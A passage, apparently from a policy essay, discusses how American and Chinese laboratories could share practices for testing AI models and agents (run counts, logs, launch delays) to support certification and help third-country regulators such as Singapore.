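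The first three exchanges and the statistical part of the fourth could support certification. They would not lead quickly to mutual recognition, but a regulator in a third country, such as Singapore, might benefit sooner than the United States or China. If American and Chinese laboratories had shown that they got the same results on the same open model, the regulator could use reports from both, with less reason to suspect that either was merely criticising the competition. The existing accreditation system is of some help, since both countries' accreditors have belonged to the international arrangement for laboratories, but a laboratory's competence in testing cables or food is not evidence that it can test agents.

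Bessent's sentence allows for all of this because it concerns the practices for testing models. Without sharing the models themselves, American and Chinese testers could explain to each other how many runs they require, which logs they keep and who can delay a launch.
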